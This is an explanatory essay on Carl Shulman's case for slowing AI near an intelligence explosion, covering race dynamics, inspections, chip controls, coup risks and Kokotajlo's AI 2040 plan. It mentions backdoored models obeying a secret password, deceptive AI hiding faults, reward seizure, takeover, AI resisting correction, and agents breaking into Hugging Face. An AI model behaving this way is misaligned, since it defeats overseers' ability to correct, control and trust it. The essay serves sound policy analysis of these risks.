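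Under a deal, everyone slows down together and nobody has to give up a lead. A bloc that is well ahead can slow down alone until its lead runs out. Companies a few months apart have much less room to do this, and Shulman doesn't expect them to restrain themselves.

### Rules for companies

If two companies are level and either would run a 10% risk of disaster by finishing first, the risk is still 10% if one drops out. A rule that made both spend six more months on safety could reduce the risk without changing who wins. Shulman told Patel that governments have to prevent this kind of race because the companies are putting the whole world at risk.

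Shulman gave the example of common rules for the United States and its allies, under which no company could go much beyond the size of earlier training runs without passing a government safety inspection. Size is a convenient trigger because large runs need data centres that are hard to hide, but it would work less well in the critical period, when better software lets developers do more with the same chips. If the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months, as he estimated in 2023, a run of the same size becomes 2.8 times as effective in a year. If it halves every month, the run becomes eight times as effective in three months without triggering an inspection. Inspectors would therefore also need to test what the models can do.

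Governments would have little time to set all this up if they started late. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Shulman described the doubling time of AI software falling from about a year to six months, then three, then one. If a law took 18 months to pass, AI software would double once or twice in that time at a pace of one doubling a year, but 18 times at a pace of one a month. Although Shulman would slow AI down late, he wants governments to start years ahead on the preparations that take a long time, such as a system for tracking where advanced chips are, even if they don't yet know whether they will need to restrict anything.

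This is why he praised the executive order on AI that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, which required developers to tell the government when they trained very powerful models and to share the results of safety tests. Shulman liked that officials could see what was coming and step in if there was evidence of danger, while barely slowing progress. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A government that wants to be able to act late would do better to put such reporting requirements in legislation, which a president can't revoke alone.

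Well-informed officials could still make the wrong decision. Shulman told Patel that they would have to choose between experts who disagreed about the danger of AI. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, had left Google to speak freely about it, while Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with him, generally dismissed it. An official who cared only about outpacing foreign rivals might promote LeCun's view because it was convenient. Shulman took some comfort that experts were no longer united in telling governments not to worry. He hoped experiments would bring the experts closer to agreement before the decisions became urgent, but thought governments might fail anyway.

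By 2024 Shulman also hoped that AI itself could advise officials. But a minister who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, its maker, has reason to doubt the answer. He suggested that political opponents could each train or audit their own AI to make accurate predictions, then compare the results. If the rival systems agreed, politicians would find it harder to dismiss the answer as partisan. That could help with factual disputes, but the systems would have to be trustworthy before the critical period, when officials would need them most.

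### Why rivals might agree

No government wants AI to overthrow it. Shulman told Patel that competition is the only reason to go through an intelligence explosion in a few months rather than a couple of years.

A deal would also protect each side from losing the race. Shulman expects that each bloc would dislike being militarily helpless against its rivals more than it would like having them helpless against it. Suppose, for illustration, that a bloc values winning at 1, losing at −3 and the present balance of power at 0. With even odds, racing is worth −1 on average, so both blocs would prefer a deal that preserved the balance, even if there were no risk of AI takeover. But a bloc that put its own chances above 75% would rather race. A bloc that believed there was a risk of takeover would need better odds than that. A large lead may therefore make a race safer while giving the leader less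 reason to sign a deal.

If researchers could show that an AI was planning to take over, each government would have more reason to slow down and to trust the other's promise to do the same. A rival's stated fear of AI is more believable when both governments can see that they face the same danger. For this reason, Shulman is enthusiastic about experiments such as testing whether a model that has behaved well will seize control of its own reward signal when it gets the chance. But the evidence may not appear in time, because a deceptive AI would try to look safe, and nobody can safely give a powerful AI a real opportunity to take over.

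He would also like the two sides to cooperate in repeated steps, with each continuing only while it can see the other doing its part. A slower transition allows more of these steps. With monthly inspections, a two-year transition has 24, compared with two in a two-month transition. In RAND's model, threats of retaliation deter less as AGI gets close. A deal that slows AI down partly addresses this problem, because it also makes AGI less likely to arrive in any given month.

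The agreement could weaken as safety measures improve, because tests will turn up fewer failures and Shulman expects people to round a risk of 1% or 0.1% down to zero and go ahead. On the earlier figures, a year of delay has to cut the risk by about three-quarters of a percentage point to break even. Another year would therefore be worthwhile if it removed a 1% risk entirely, but not if it only halved it, and governments could reasonably disagree about which to expect. Small risks also add up when people keep accepting them. Ten separate steps, each with a 1% risk, carry a combined risk of nearly 10%.

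### Chips and inspections

Governments can physically control the supply chain for chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and American export controls depend heavily on Dutch cooperation. Shulman thinks the Netherlands should use this position to get assurances now, perhaps by treaty, that a United States with a large AI lead won't claim the resources of the oceans and space for itself or use AI to interfere in other countries' elections. He thinks the Dutch should also develop enough AI expertise to check those assurances, and could place staff in American data centres.

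Export controls can help a bloc keep the lead that makes a race safer, but Shulman also cites them as a sign of the rivalry that makes a deal harder. A country that can't buy chips has a reason to build its own chip industry, and outsiders then have less control over the country through the supply chain.

To verify a deal, governments would need to check that known data centres are used only as their owners declare and that nobody is hiding others. They would also want to know whose orders the AI would follow in a crisis. A developer could train a model to behave normally until it received a secret password, then switch sides. Shulman compares the problem to checking Windows for hidden flaws, where foreign security agencies find some but can't be sure of finding them all.

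The problem is hardest when one country is ahead. The country behind can't judge the more advanced AI for itself, and the leader won't want to hand over a copy, because that would give away much of its bargaining power. Inspectors from both sides could watch the code and training data from the start, which might be easier than finding a backdoor in the finished model. Or the countries could share a simple training recipe and each train their own AI. Each could then trust its own system, but more governments would have AI that could help make weapons of mass destruction.

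The 2013 race model's warning about openness applies to knowledge of a rival's capability, but Shulman mainly wants governments to share evidence of how dangerous the AI is and whether each side is keeping its promises. Knowing the danger gives both sides a reason to slow down, and knowing that a rival is keeping its promises removes a reason to speed up. However, inspections could also reveal capability. Someone who studies training data to check an AI's loyalties may also learn how good it is and how to copy it, which would shorten the leader's lead. Inspectors could limit what they reveal by reporting only yes-or-no answers where possible, such as whether a data centre had exceeded an agreed limit.

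### What if the leader abuses its lead?

A lead long enough for careful safety work may also be long enough to dominate everyone else, and this danger exists within countries too. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that democracies survive partly because the losers of an election expect decent treatment and another chance to win. Anyone planning a coup also needs soldiers who will go along with it. If AI replaces soldiers and police, that protection disappears, and he thinks this could happen within a single term of office.

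Shulman wants governments to share control of the most advanced AI before anyone has that much power. Setting or changing the AI's aims would require a supermajority that includes opposition parties, and courts would settle disputes quickly. Allies would take part in audits. He also suggested holding elections more often while technology was changing so fast.

Military AI would have to refuse illegal orders, as human soldiers are supposed to. It would also have to resist illegal attempts to reprogram it, or a plotter could remove that safeguard before giving the orders.

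Wiblin objected that the United States could replace an approved model as soon as it had a decisive advantage. Shulman replied that AIs as capable as people could report attempts to steal or reprogram them. But he conceded that some of the technical problems might be very difficult. For example, a company supplying the US military might build in a code word that made its AI obey the company. The law may not make clear whom to obey either. In Latin American constitutional crises, the president, congress and supreme court have sometimes disagreed, leaving the army to pick a side.

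AI that resists reprogramming may also resist its developers' attempts to correct it if they have accidentally given it the wrong aims. To remain correctable, it would have to tell lawful corrections from unlawful ones and be disposed to allow the lawful ones. This protection against coups therefore depends on the alignment work that the lead is supposed to make time for.

Shared control takes time as well. If a leader four months ahead needed two weeks to get political approval at each of five doublings, approvals alone would use up more than half its lead.

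### Kokotajlo's plan for a slowdown

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt graded plans from A to D by how much political will and time would be available. *AI 2040*, a later Plan A published in July 2026 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, is a detailed version of the deal at the top of Shulman's ranking. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the six authors also wanted to make AI companies more transparent and spread power among more companies and countries.

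Kokotajlo explained the plan in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Each country would regulate its own companies and could check what the others were doing. AI would continue to improve until the mid-2030s, when it would outperform top human experts. Governments would then hold it at that level until alignment was solved.

About 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and the checks might add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

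Kokotajlo wants much more time than Shulman's second choice would provide. A bloc with a comfortable lead might spend six or 12 months on the critical period, but Kokotajlo thinks alignment will probably take more than a year. He isn't sure that even a decade would be enough, and thinks it probably wouldn't be if humans did all the research. Developers may have to stop and start again several times.

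Rodriguez asked why they couldn't just fix each problem as it appeared, as OpenAI could after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Shulman replied that a clever misaligned AI might hide its faults until it was too late to fix them. If he is right, a lead of a few months could reduce the danger but would probably be too short to solve the problem.

The plan gives up the lead in return for that time. Companies would publish almost everything about how they train AI, which would leave others free to catch up. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* compares the plan to an arms control deal that lets both countries take their time without worrying that the other is cutting corners.

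If the deal collapsed, though, the two sides would be nearly level, which is when the race model predicts the least caution. They might also have 10 or 100 times as much computing power as when they signed. Kokotajlo therefore wants them to destroy any data centres built since signing if the deal breaks down. That would remove the extra computing power, but the published research would still be available.

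Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that good verification doesn't settle which country stays ahead. Access to American research and time to catch up would attract China to a deal, but those are the terms Washington would be least likely to accept. If the deal preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment. Shulman's idea of making promises early might help, because neither side yet knows exactly what it would be giving up, though the United States already believes it has a lead to protect.

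*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes the monitoring in detail but doesn't say how the two countries would make decisions. They would need to agree on how to respond to an ambiguous test result and on when AI was safe enough to continue. Kokotajlo expects hundreds of officials to be in constant contact, like the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War. That could work while both sides feel threatened, but once one side thought the risk had fallen to 1%, they would have no obvious way to settle a dispute.

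The plan puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20%. Kokotajlo thinks that even then there would be about a 15% chance of catastrophe. Together, these estimates imply a 4 to 17% chance that the plan happens and catastrophe is avoided, so governments and companies also need a fallback.

One fallback is Plan C, in which a responsible leading company might slow down for several months without a deal. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises what such a company should focus on. Shulman didn't include Plan C in his ranking. It is more hopeful than a close race between companies, but it depends on one company being ahead and willing to use up its lead.

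Kokotajlo also now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match its rules. One possible rule would reserve 80% of a company's computing power for customers and leave 20% for research. He argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because much of China's progress builds on American work. Shulman accepts part of that argument, but expects a rival to close the gap when the leader slows down alone. Shulman and Kokotajlo could still both support a domestic rule if it restrained American companies equally and took effect mainly in the critical period.

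### How governments stood in autumn 2026

Events in autumn 2026 were closer to the company race Shulman fears than to either situation he prefers. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

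Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. Even if the suit fails, the threat of similar suits gives companies a reason to avoid such talks. A government safety rule would avoid much of this problem because the companies wouldn't have to make agreements with each other.

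On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web pointed out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. Sharing warnings could help build the trust Shulman has in mind, but the United States and China, the two governments that most need to trust each other, wouldn't be exchanging them.

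Trump's position left some room for a deal. In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. A verified agreement that slowed both countries could meet that condition, but he might find it harder to accept one that let China catch up. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*. Inspections that could stop a training run would be hard to reconcile with that opposition.

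Four days later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). If they met that deadline, they would have a framework by November 2027, about 13 months before the end of 2028, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research. In that time they would have to train inspectors, install equipment and test whether the system worked. Shulman's advice about chip tracking implies that governments should start this work before they agree on the framework.
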